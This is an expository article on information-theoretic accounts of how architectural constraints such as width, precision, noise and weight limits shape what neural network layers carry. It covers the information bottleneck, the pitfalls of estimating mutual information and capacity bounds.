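# How architectural constraints change what a neural network learns: information-theoretic accounts

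## What is meant by the information in a layer, and by a constraint on it?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the animal in it, through a series of layers. A layer is a list of numbers, one for each of its units, and the network computes each layer from the one before it, using weights that training adjusts. An architectural constraint is a restriction built into the structure of part of a network. Designers may give a layer fewer units, allow its units only two values, block the error signal that would change its weights, or require each unit to predict a concept that people have a word for. Some do this to save memory or improve accuracy on new data, while others hope to be able to understand the restricted part.

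Information theory provides a unit, the bit, for describing what such a restriction does. The theory began in engineering with Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which studied how to reproduce a message at the far end of a noisy channel. Since about 2015, some researchers have treated each layer of a network as a message about the input. They ask how many bits about the input a layer carries, and how many of those are relevant to the answer.

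### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a random quantity X is the average uncertainty about its value. With p(x) for the probability of the value x,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, three fair coins have three bits, and a coin with heads on both sides has none. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

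$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

The mutual information between X and Y is the number of bits that knowing Y removes from the uncertainty about X. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list its basic properties: it is the same in both directions, never negative, and zero only when X and Y are independent. Processing either quantity cannot increase it, and a one-to-one re-coding leaves it unchanged.

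Because of that last property, applying any reversible map to a layer, however complicated, leaves its mutual information with the input and with the answer unchanged. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) deliberately treats a whole layer as a single variable and counts two layers as equivalent when a reversible map connects them, even if their individual units encode entirely different features. The paper also notes that randomly shuffling the input patterns does not change mutual information, so for a rule without noise, the measure cannot distinguish a simple rule from one that is close to random. It addresses this by making the rule probabilistic, so that the probability of each answer varies with the distance to the boundary between answers.

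### A network as a chain

Write X for the input, Y for the target (the correct answer), T₁, T₂ and so on for the layers, and Ŷ for the network's guess. In a plain feed-forward network these form a chain:

$$Y \to X \to T_1 \to T_2 \to \dots \to \hat{Y}.$$

The arrow from Y to X can look backwards. It means only that the layers have no access to the target except through the input. For any such chain the data-processing inequality holds: a later layer cannot carry more information about the input, or about the target, than the layer that feeds it. In symbols, for any layer Tᵢ and the one after it,

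$$I(T_{i+1};Y) \le I(T_i;Y) \quad\text{and}\quad I(X;T_{i+1}) \le I(X;T_i).$$

The input limits the first layer to I(X;Y) bits about the target and H(X) bits about the input itself.

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, concluded that once a layer has lost information about the target, no later layer can recover it. This applies only when the layers form a chain. Some networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer and add it back further on. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, note that single layers in such a network need not form a chain, although the blocks that the connections span still do.

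These inequalities imply that the raw pixels already carry all the information about the target that any layer can carry, yet no simple formula reads the animal's name off the pixels. The layers therefore cannot add information about the target. They discard some of what came in and put the rest into another form, but mutual information reflects only the discarding.

### The information bottleneck objective

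Which bits should a layer discard? Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from an older problem, that of compressing a signal when some loss is acceptable. The standard theory requires the engineer to say beforehand how bad each kind of error is, and for a signal such as speech hardly anyone knows. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, and it keeps all the words. For someone who wants to know who was speaking, though, it is a poor summary. Their solution was to let a second variable Y define relevance: the words, or the speaker's identity. The task is then to find a summary T of X that minimises

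$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term is the cost of what T carries about the input, and the second is the credit for what T carries about the target. The number β sets the exchange rate. At β = 0 the best summary maps every input to a single point, and as β grows the best summary becomes more and more detailed. (Papers differ on where they put β. Achille and Soatto attach it to the input term, so that a larger β in their formula means more compression.)

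Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best summary:

$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{p(t)}{Z(x,\beta)}\, \exp\!\big(-\beta\, D_{KL}[\,p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid t)\,]\big).$$

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the prediction from t approximates the prediction from x. Inputs that give the same prediction about Y therefore get the same summary, however much they differ otherwise.

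Ideally, a layer is both sufficient and minimal, in the statistical sense. It is sufficient if it keeps all the information the input has about the target, that is, if I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). It is minimal if no other sufficient layer carries less information about the input. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) explains that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient summary, so the objective trades off the two conditions to find approximate ones. Using mutual information for both terms is less well founded than the algebra makes it look. According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), the choice seems to have come from an intuition about relevance and meaning, and was linked to a well-posed coding problem only later.

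### The information plane, with three coins

The information plane plots each layer T as a point, with its information about the input, I(X;T), on the horizontal axis and its information about the target, I(T;Y), on the vertical axis. No layer can lie above the diagonal, because T gets all its information about Y from X, and none can lie higher than H(Y). Over training, each layer's point traces a path. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, calls a rise in I(T;Y) fitting and a fall in I(X;T) compression.

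As an example of how to read the chart, let the input X be three fair bits, A, B and C, and let the target Y be A. X has three bits of entropy and Y has one. A layer that copies A removes one bit of uncertainty about X and all uncertainty about Y, so it sits at (1, 1). A layer that copies C also removes one bit of uncertainty about X but none about Y, so it sits at (1, 0). A layer that holds both A and C sits at (2, 1).

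| Layer | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits | Bottleneck objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = a constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| T = A | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| T = (A, C) | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| T = X | 3 | 1 | 3 − β |

The last three layers are all sufficient, but only T = A is minimal among them. For any β above 1, T = A also minimizes the objective, with a value of 1 − β. For β below 1, the constant layer minimizes it instead, because keeping a bit about the target adds 1 to the objective and subtracts only β. At β = 1, the constant and the copy of A tie.

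Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) proved in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that this jump from nothing to everything happens whenever the input determines the target, as in most classification data. The best achievable points then run up the diagonal to the corner where T is a copy of Y, here (1, 1), and continue along a flat line. Varying β finds the corner but skips the points below it. The skipped points are uninteresting, because a layer can reach any of them by outputting Y some of the time and a fixed 0 the rest of the time. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that being on the best curve does not by itself make a representation interesting or useful. They also conclude that the layers of a classifier with few errors cannot trade prediction against compression, because they must all lie near the top of the plane and can differ only in horizontal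 position.

Counting gives the coordinates for three coins, but they are hard to measure in a trained network with real-valued units.

### What designers restrict

Architectural constraints differ in what they limit, and the bits do not respond to all of them in the same way.

Width is the number of units in a layer, and precision is the set of values that a unit may take. Width alone does not set a ceiling on information, since a single unit free to take any value can hold all three coins as the number 4A + 2B + C. Width and precision together do set one. For example, k binary units have 2ᵏ joint states and so carry at most k bits. Noise lowers the ceiling further by making states harder to tell apart. A common source of noise is dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. Achille and Soatto cite dropout as an example of a bottleneck between layers, along with pooling,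 which merges neighbouring units into fewer.

Restricting a unit's connections limits which information can reach it, as well as how much. A unit connected only to C can do no better than (1, 0), however large its capacity. Weight sharing forces several connections to use the same weight. A unit that must weigh A, B and C equally can reflect only how many of the coins came up 1, which puts it at about (1.81, 0.31), or nearly two bits about the input and less than a third of a bit about the target. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, share weights across positions. Tishby and Zaslavsky describe weight sharing as a way to account for symmetries in the data. In images, the symmetry is that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left.

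A constraint can also apply to the error signal, the correction sent to each layer during training that specifies how its weights should change to reduce the final error. A designer can block that signal, freeze the layer, or train the layer on a local goal. These restrictions don't change the layer's capacity. Two binary units could still hold A, but without a signal from the target to steer them towards it, they could equally end up holding B and C.

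With assigned meaning, the designer decides in advance what a unit will represent. Concept bottleneck models, the main example, predict human-named concepts at an intermediate layer and compute the answer from that layer.

All of these differ from a penalty in the loss, the score that training tries to lower. A constraint holds for every setting of the weights throughout training, whereas a penalty raises the loss but training can still settle on weights that incur it. Achille and Soatto separate the two in their theory. Their form of the bottleneck objective is the usual training loss plus a penalty on I(X;T), and narrow or noisy layers are a separate way to achieve the same end. The two methods are not interchangeable. If the layer in the coin example can carry at most half a bit, the best it can do is a noisy copy of A that carries half a bit. By the result of Kolchinsky and colleagues,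 no penalty weight β makes that layer the unique optimum. A real architecture also limits which functions of the input the network can compute, so the network may be unable to produce the best layer under a given limit.

Constraints on structure and constraints on the loss are not cleanly separate when units are assigned meanings. This usually requires both a structure that forces the answer to pass through the concept units and a loss term that ties each unit to its label.

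### Transparency

Here, transparency means that a person who examines part of a network can say what it stands for and can predict how changing it affects the output. One ability does not guarantee the other, as the coin example shows. Suppose a layer has two binary units, one holding C and the other holding "A differs from C". Together they determine A, so the layer is sufficient and sits at (2, 1), the same point as the plain pair (A, C). A person can correctly say that the first unit stands for C. Because C has nothing to do with the target, that person will expect flipping the unit to leave the answer unchanged, but it flips the answer every time.

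The information plane cannot distinguish these two layers, and its users disagree on how much that matters. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents the plane as a way to interpret how training proceeds. Geiger classes it with tools that explain networks to machine-learning experts, rather than tools that explain decisions to end users through rules, pictures or other concepts a person can grasp. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby go further, arguing that interpreting single units can be meaningless because so many different networks reach essentially the same performance.

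There is still a good argument that a layer with less information is more transparent. A nuisance is anything that affects the input but has no bearing on the target, such as C. Achille and Soatto proved that a sufficient layer can carry at most I(X;T) − I(X;Y) bits about any nuisance. The layer (A, C) reaches its bound of one bit. If a layer with a ceiling of one bit still supports the right answer, its bound is zero, so it cannot contain any information about C. The ceiling also leaves fewer possibilities for a person to consider. One binary unit can carry the target in only two ways, as A or as its opposite, while two binary units can do it in 1,812 ways, most of which include information about B or C.

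The argument concerns the information in the whole layer, but a person interpreting the layer has to read individual units. Suppose the target is a pair of bits (A, B) and the layer has two binary units, just enough to hold the pair. Of the 24 codes that preserve the target, 16 have a unit that holds "A differs from B", yet all 24 share one point in the plane. The limit therefore removes all irrelevant information but still permits mostly codes in which A and B are not held in separate units. The claim to be tested is that limiting what a part of a network can carry makes it easier to say what that part stands for and to predict what happens when someone changes it. Whether this is true depends on which codes training finds under the limit, as well as on which codes the limit permits.

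## Can that information be measured in a trained network?

Testing that claim requires measuring the information in a real layer. A layer's information about the target is the easier of the information plane's two coordinates to estimate. It is at most H(Y), which for ten equally common classes is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a data set of moderate size can often give a fair estimate. A layer's information about the input is harder to estimate. In an ordinary network its true value is usually either infinite or constant, so the finite, changing curves that researchers have plotted must reflect something else.

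### Why the true value is infinite or constant

An ordinary trained network is deterministic: the same input always produces the same activations, which are the values of the units. Someone who knows the input therefore has no uncertainty left about the layer, and

$$I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid X) = H(T).$$

Now suppose the input varies continuously and a single unit's activation is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each decimal digit of the activation adds 3.3 bits of information about the input. The input determines all of the infinitely many digits, so the total information is infinite.

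*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proved that this happens in every layer for almost every choice of weights. The proof assumes that the input distribution has a continuous part. It also assumes that the activation function, which turns a unit's weighted sum into its output, either is smooth and strictly increasing or stretches and shrinks distances only within fixed limits. Common choices such as tanh, the sigmoid and the leaky ReLU qualify, but the plain ReLU, which outputs 0 for every negative sum, and step functions do not. Layers built from those can have a discrete set of outputs and finite information.

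Digital images are not strictly continuous, since each pixel takes one of 256 levels, but Geiger argues that a continuous distribution is still the appropriate model for so large a space. Treating the inputs as a finite list doesn't help much either. If the input is one of N equally likely examples, its entropy is log₂ N, and as long as no two examples produce exactly the same activations, the activations determine the example and the layer carries all log₂ N bits. The network that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby studied has 4,096 possible inputs and tanh units, so the true mutual information between the input and each hidden layer is 12 bits for almost any weights, trained or untrained.

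Training can change this number only by making two examples coincide exactly. Amjad and Geiger point out that the information bottleneck objective is therefore flat almost everywhere as a function of the weights, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

Halving the width of a tanh layer usually leaves I(X;T) unchanged. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a deterministic network can store information in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations, even when deeper layers have fewer units.

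### Binning measures clustering

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby got finite values by rounding each unit's output into one of 30 equal bins. They recorded which combination of bins each example produced and computed the entropy of those combinations. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation on the same network with bins of several sizes. As the bins shrank, the curves flattened at 12 bits. Since the true value does not change, the rise and fall seen with larger bins must come from the binning.

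The binned estimate falls when more examples share a bin, which happens when their activations move closer together. Geiger illustrates this with 512 examples in four equally common classes. If the bins are finer than the gaps between examples, each example has its own bin and the estimate is log₂ 512, or 9 bits. If each class forms a tight cluster and each cluster has its own bin, the estimate is 2 bits. If one bin holds all the examples, the estimate is zero. Changing the bin width can produce all three estimates from the same activations. Halving all the activations has the same effect as doubling the bin width, so a penalty on large weights can lower the estimate just by shrinking the layer's output.

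This is a particular problem when studying architectural constraints, because the number of available bins depends on the architecture. With 30 bins per unit, three units have 27,000 combinations and ten units have about 590 trillion. Geiger describes a network whose hidden layers had 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units. Throughout training, the estimate for the two-unit third layer was lower than the estimate for the twelve-unit fourth layer. The fourth layer is computed from the third, so by the data-processing inequality its true value cannot be higher. If binned information drops when a layer is narrowed, the cause may only be that there are fewer bins.

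Wide layers cause the opposite problem. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and sorted each unit's output into just two bins. The estimated entropy of every layer stayed near log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, throughout training, because nearly all of the 10,000 test images still produced a unique combination of bins. Distances between examples showed clustering by class that was not visible in the binned entropy of the whole layer.

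Other estimators avoid bins but still depend on distance. One kernel measure builds a matrix A of similarities between all pairs of examples, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to one, and computes

$$S_\alpha(A) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2 \operatorname{tr}(A^\alpha),$$

with α close to 1. The trace, tr, is the sum of the eigenvalues. If the examples form m equally large clusters, tight and far apart, then A has m eigenvalues of 1/m and the formula gives log₂ m. In other words, it counts clusters, and the width of the kernel decides what counts as one. Estimators based on the distance to an example's nearest neighbours also depend on geometry.

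Geiger concludes that information planes made with different estimators cannot be compared, even though their axes have the same labels. He still thinks the plane is worth drawing as a two-number summary of a layer's geometry. That seems right, provided users describe a falling curve as examples moving closer together and state the bin or kernel width they used.

### Noise in the network and noise in the measurement

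Noise can make the true value finite, because it blurs the fine digits. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes noise that is part of the network's operation from noise or binning that researchers add only when they measure.

Goldfeld and colleagues took the first route and added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit. They explain the effect using a single tanh unit and four inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output and the information is zero. As the weight grows, the outputs separate. If the inputs are equally likely, the unit can carry at most 2 bits. Further growth pushes the first three inputs onto the flat end of the tanh curve, where the noise makes them indistinguishable. Once they have merged completely, the unit carries only the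 class information, which is about 0.81 bits because the classes are unequal in size.

With larger noise, the three inputs are never distinguishable, so the information rises as the two classes separate. The same movement of the outputs can therefore appear as a loss of information at one noise level and a gain at another.

A noisy network seems to be a reasonable substitute for an ordinary one when the noise is small. On MNIST, Goldfeld and colleagues counted about 50 errors without noise, 51 with a noise level of 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. At the low levels, the layers also resembled those of the noiseless network. However, the number of samples needed to estimate the information grows exponentially with the width of the layer. For a network with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units, the theorem required four billion samples to keep the error within a tenth of the plotted range.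 The experimenters used four million, after checking that adding more did not change the estimate.

Adding noise only in the measurement is easier. Kernel density estimation, for example, in effect computes the information that the layer would carry if someone added Gaussian noise to it. But the network was trained without that noise, and a fixed amount of it blurs small activations more than large ones. Saxe and colleagues, who used the method, admit in a passage quoted by Geiger that different architectures then no longer share "a common currency of mutual information". Comparing a constrained network with an unconstrained one requires a measure that means the same thing in both.

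The method can also fail on the easier coordinate, information about the target. One study that Geiger reviews reported 96.93% accuracy for a digit classifier but only about 1 bit of information about the target in its last layer. These figures are incompatible. Fano's inequality, which links accuracy to information, implies that such accuracy on ten equally likely digits requires at least about 3 bits.

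### Counting the patterns of binary units

If each unit takes only two values, the true information is finite even without added noise. A layer of D binary units has 2ᴰ possible patterns, and I(X;T) is the entropy of the patterns that the data produce. The plug-in estimator counts how often each pattern occurs among N examples, treats those frequencies as probabilities, and puts them into the entropy formula.

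The estimate becomes unreliable when there are many possible patterns. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) use a theoretical result that the required sample size grows roughly as k²/log² k, where k is the number of possible patterns. Adding one unit doubles k, so it nearly quadruples the required sample. When patterns far outnumber the N examples, nearly every example shows a new pattern, each observed pattern gets a frequency of 1/N, and the estimate is close to log₂ N regardless of the true value.

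| Examples, N | Binary units that N can support | Largest possible true entropy | Saturation value, log₂ N |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 800 | about 7 | 7 bits | 9.6 bits |
| 10,000 | about 10 | 10 bits | 13.3 bits |

The first row is the validation set of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's small synthetic problem, and the second is the MNIST test set. In both rows, the saturation value is more than a layer of the supported width could carry, so a reading close to log₂ N is a warning sign. A lower reading may still be inaccurate, because the estimate falls below the true value before it levels off. Nothnagel and Geiger demonstrated this with 1,000 samples from artificial layers of known entropy, where the estimates began to fall short at seven or eight units. For 20 fair and independent units, the true entropy is 20 bits, but no estimate from 1,000 samples can exceed 10.

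These limits cast doubt on earlier work with discrete networks. Raj and colleagues analysed layers of 20 binary units, which have about a million patterns, but MNIST has at most tens of thousands of images. Low precision does not solve the problem for wider layers either. Eight units with 8 bits each have about 10¹⁹ patterns, and Nothnagel and Geiger estimate that measurement would need around 10³⁵ samples.

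A layer that uses only a few of its patterns needs fewer examples than the rule requires, but using this exception to defend a measurement means assuming the low entropy that the measurement was supposed to establish. Nothnagel and Geiger add that estimates near log₂ N early in training show that saturation did occur in the earlier studies. They expect better estimators to work for slightly wider layers, but not for contemporary networks with the usual data sets. In their own study of training, they restricted the analysis almost entirely to layers of ten units or fewer.

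### Trained estimators and a limit on guarantees

A different approach trains a second network to do the measuring. The best-known example is MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator of Belghazi and colleagues. Its network f gives a score to a pair consisting of an input and a set of activations. Training pushes the score up for true pairs and down for shuffled pairs, in which the activations belong to some other input. For any bounded f,

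$$I(X;T) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[e^{f}],$$

where the information is in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. The better the scores separate the pairs, the higher the bound.

Estimating the second term is risky because of the exponential. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider the most favourable sample, in which every true pair scores F and every shuffled pair scores 0. The formula then gives F nats, however large F is. But an event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing in N samples. If some unseen shuffled pairs with that probability also score F, the second term is at least F − ln N, so the formula gives at most ln N nats. An estimator must allow for that possibility if its lower bound is to be guaranteed valid.

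The general result of McAllester and Stratos applies to every method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Suppose that a method takes N samples, with N at least 50, and returns a lower bound that is correct with 99% probability for any distribution whatsoever. Then with at least 96% probability the number it returns is no higher than

$$2\ln N + 5 \ \text{nats}.$$

The proof replaces the true distribution with a substitute that keeps the probabilities of the most common values and spreads the remaining probability evenly over a limited number of rare ones. The substitute has low entropy, but its rare values hardly ever repeat in N draws, so the pattern of repeats looks the same as in draws from the true distribution. A method that must be correct for the substitute therefore cannot give a high value for the true distribution.

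For 10,000 samples, the ceiling is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion samples. The ceiling is high enough to measure information about the target, which is at most 3.3 bits for ten classes, but too low to certify hundreds of bits about an image.

Belghazi and colleagues had claimed that MINE needs far fewer samples. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to an error in the proof, which applied an inequality for bounded quantities to f instead of to its exponential.

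The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for all distributions, so a method that assumes something about the data, or has no guarantee, can return a larger estimate. McAllester and Stratos propose one that trains models to estimate two entropies and then subtracts the second from the first. Each estimate is too high on average, so their difference could err in either direction. They report that it did better than lower-bound methods on synthetic data. Such a method may be useful, but the only reason to trust it is its accuracy on known cases, and it cannot make an infinite quantity finite. Geiger notes that MINE also performs poorly when the quantity is infinite, and that Elad and colleagues therefore added noise before using it, which made the result depend on the geometry again.

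### Probes and usable information

The measures so far do not account for how hard it is to extract information from a layer. Amjad and Geiger constructed two networks whose outputs contain the same information about the input, and both contain the full bit about a binary target. Applying a threshold of one half to the first output recovers the target completely, but applying it to the second recovers nothing, so the second requires a more elaborate rule.

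Usable information includes the reader in the definition. Let V be a family of permitted readers, such as all linear classifiers. Each reader q turns the activations t into probabilities q(y|t) for the possible answers. The usable information is then the uncertainty that the best of them removes:

$$I_V(T \to Y) = H(Y) - \min_{q \in V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y \mid T)\big].$$

If V contains every possible reader, this equals the ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family it can only be lower.

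Usable information differs between the two coin layers that share a point in the information plane. The first layer holds A and C, and the second holds C and whether A differs from C. A linear classifier gets the full bit about A from the first layer and nothing from the second, because neither unit in the second layer, nor any weighted sum of the two, helps it predict A. Usable information can also increase from layer to layer. If a later layer computes A from the second pair, the linearly usable information about A rises from zero to one bit, even though that layer receives no new information.

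Researchers estimate usable information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from a layer's activations. The entropy of the quantity minus the probe's average loss on new examples estimates how much information that probe extracts. The best probe in the family may extract more, so the estimate is a lower bound, subject to sampling error. A good score is evidence that the information is present in a form such a probe can use. A poor score may mean that the information is absent, that it is in another form, or that the probe's training went badly. Neither score shows that the network uses the information. For example, a probe can predict C from the pair (A, C) even when the network computes its answer from A alone.

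The reader can also be a generator used to reconstruct the input from the activations. Darlow and Storkey used one for images, and Geiger quotes their caution that the estimate covers "usable information, in as much as it can recover the images". Choosing a reader takes as much judgement as choosing a bin width, but the choice is easier to defend because it refers to something outside the measurement. For example, if the question is what a person can learn from a layer with a linear probe, the linear family is the right one.

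### Effective information

A probe is passive, in that it reads the activations that the data happen to produce. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, intervene on the layer instead. They set all its units to random values, independently and evenly over their range, let the next layer respond, bin the activations of both layers, and compute the mutual information between them:

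$$EI = I(T_i;T_{i+1}) \quad \text{with } T_i \text{ set to uniform noise}.$$

Because the experimenter supplies the noise, any information that reaches the next layer came through the connections. Effective information therefore measures the connections between two layers, regardless of the data the network normally receives. For a single connection into a sigmoid unit, it is low when the weight is small, peaks at a weight of about 2.72, and falls again as larger weights push the unit's output toward 0 or 1.

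Marrow and colleagues also add up the information that each unit alone passes to each unit in the next layer, and compare the sum with the joint value. The gap gives some indication of transparency. Suppose we apply this method to the step from the coin layer to the answer. With the pair (A, C), the joint value is one bit, and the first unit alone accounts for all of it. With C and "A differs from C", the joint value is again one bit, but each unit alone contributes zero, because the effect of flipping one depends entirely on the other. Studying the units one at a time would therefore miss everything that the second layer does.

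The method has so far been practical only for very small networks. Marrow and colleagues used ten million random samples for each measurement. To limit the computation, they shrank the MNIST images to 5 × 5 pixels, dropped half of the digits, and used hidden layers of six units. They answer the infinity problem by observing that it assumes infinitely many bins, and that the value converges when the number of bins is fixed. This is correct, but the size of the result then depends on the number of bins. In their single-connection tests, the curves kept their shape from 8 bins to 64, but their height changed. Comparisons made with the same number of bins are therefore safer than absolute values in bits. Random activations also include combinations that no real input would produce, so a layer can have high effective information and still carry little information about the data it actually receives.

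### Which measure supports which claim

The measures license different statements about a constrained layer, even when all of them come out in bits.

| Measure | What the number reflects | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Binned, kernel or nearest-neighbour estimate of I(X;T) | Spacing and scale of activations | Examples moved closer together, at a stated resolution |
| I(X;T) with noise built into the network | Inputs that remain distinguishable despite the noise | The noisy network kept or lost information about the input |
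| Plug-in count for binary units | Variety of activation patterns | The layer carries this many bits, if the sample is large enough for its width |
| Trained lower bound, such as MINE | Separation of true pairs from shuffled ones | The layer carries at least a modest amount, if the bound accounts for sampling error |
| Probe or usable information | Success of a chosen kind of reader | A reader of that kind can extract this quantity |
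| Effective information | Transmission of random activations | The wiring passes changes on to the next layer |

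## How much information can a given structure let through?

Some limits on how much information a layer can carry can be worked out from its structure, without measurement. A layer's capacity is the largest number of bits about the input that it could carry under any setting of the weights, so training cannot push the layer's information above that number.

### Counting states

The simplest ceiling comes from counting. A layer that can take M different states has an entropy of at most log₂ M, which it reaches when all M states are equally common. Its information about the input cannot exceed its entropy, so

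$$I(X;T) \le H(T) \le \log_2 M.$$

A set of k binary units can carry at most k bits. A unit that picks one of C codes can carry at most log₂ C bits, so a choice among 1,024 codes has the same limit as ten binary units. These limits hold for any data and any amount of noise.

The limit also applies to later layers. If three binary units feed a layer of 100 binary units, the second layer has 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, but for any given weights at most eight of them ever occur. *The capacity of feedforward neural networks* (2019) uses this fact to show how a narrow layer restricts the layers after it. (There, "capacity" means something else: it measures how many different functions a network can compute.)

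Counting the possible states of real-valued units limits how much information they can carry only if their precision is finite, and even then the limit is high. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* that a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold at most 32,768 bits.

### A noisy layer with limited weights

Noise puts a lower and more informative limit on how much information real-valued units can let through. *On the Maximum Mutual Information Capacity of Neural Architectures* (Foggo and Yu, 2020) derives this limit for a layer that computes a weighted sum of its Gaussian inputs and adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each unit. The squares of all the weights can sum to at most F. Without this constraint the information would have no upper limit, because larger weights could make the signal arbitrarily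 large relative to the noise.

The derivation splits the input into its principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … The best weights treat each component separately, and a layer of N units can use at most N of them. If component i receives a share pᵢ of the squared weight, the layer carries

$$I(X;T) = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{p_i\lambda_i}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sum_i p_i \le F.$$

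What remains is to divide F among the components. A small increase in pᵢ adds information in proportion to 1/(pᵢ + σ²/λᵢ). At the optimum this gain must be the same for every component in use, since otherwise moving some weight from one to another would raise the total. Therefore pᵢ + σ²/λᵢ has a common value μ, and

$$p_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_i}\right).$$

Engineers call this water-filling. Imagine a tank whose floor has one step for each component, at height σ²/λᵢ. Pour in F units of water, and the surface settles at μ. Strong components have low steps and fill first, while a weak component stays dry if its step is above the surface. With k components under water, the capacity is

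$$C = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log_2\frac{\mu\lambda_i}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{k}\left(F + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_i}\right).$$

For example, with input variances of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, a noise variance of 1 and F = 2, the steps have heights 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Units in the layer | Water level μ | Squared weight on each component | Capacity, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2 | 1.585 |
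| 2 | 1.375 | 1.125, 0.875 | 1.959 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1, 0.75, 0.25 | 1.983 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.983 |

The second unit adds 0.37 bits, the third adds 0.02, and the fourth adds nothing. Beyond three units, the weights rather than the width limit the capacity. The second component comes into use only when F exceeds 0.25, the third when it exceeds 1.25, and the fourth when it exceeds 4.25. A new component starts with zero weight, so the capacity does not jump at these thresholds, although Foggo and Yu call them points of discontinuity.

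The figures assume Gaussian inputs, but they are also upper bounds for other inputs with the same variances and correlations, because a Gaussian input maximises the information that such a layer carries when these are fixed. With other inputs, the layer may be unable to reach the bounds. Foggo and Yu also prove that adding a ReLU after the weighted sum leaves the maximum unchanged. The layer approaches this maximum when every unit's bias is so large that the sum is almost never negative, which leaves the ReLU with almost no effect. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce such biases.

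Water-filling ranks components by variance, without regard to the target, which is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in transparency. Suppose the target depends only on the fourth component. A one-unit layer at full capacity carries 1.585 bits about the input and none about the target. If the unit puts all its weight on the fourth component instead, it carries only half a bit about the input, all of it relevant to the target. Training to predict the target should favour this second weighting, even though it leaves the layer well below capacity.

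Foggo and Yu recommend choosing an architecture with a capacity just large enough for the task. They rely on an earlier bound on how much information about the target a network can lose by learning from a finite sample, and this bound grows in proportion to I(X;T). But the bound is only an upper limit, so a layer with a high capacity may still lose very little.

### Parts in series and in parallel

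Foggo and Yu give two rules for a whole network: parts in series have the capacity of the part with the lowest capacity, and the capacities of parallel parts add. The narrowest layer therefore limits the capacity of a stack of linear layers. In the example, layers of 4, 2 and 4 units have a joint capacity of 1.959 bits, provided that the limit F applies to the product of their weight matrices.

The rules are best read as upper limits. By the data-processing inequality, a series can carry no more information than its weakest part, but it may carry less because noise accumulates. A binary unit that flips its value 11% of the time can carry about half a bit. Two such units in a row flip the value about 20% of the time and can carry only 0.29 bits. Foggo and Yu avoid this accumulation in their theorem on deep networks by adding noise only at the last layer.

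That choice causes a different problem for networks with ReLUs. A noise-free layer has no limit on how much information it can pass, but in a linear stack it still restricts the later layers, which cannot vary in more directions than it has units. Layers with ReLUs can get around this restriction if their weights are large enough, because one unit can encode all three coins as a single number that later layers can unpack. Foggo and Yu's proof for deep ReLU networks refers back to the single-layer argument, which does not cover such packing. Their claim about the narrowest layer is therefore safest for linear stacks, or where the narrowest layer is noisy.

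The capacities of parallel parts add exactly when the parts receive independent inputs. For example, two binary units that receive the same coin flip can each carry one bit, but together they carry only one bit.

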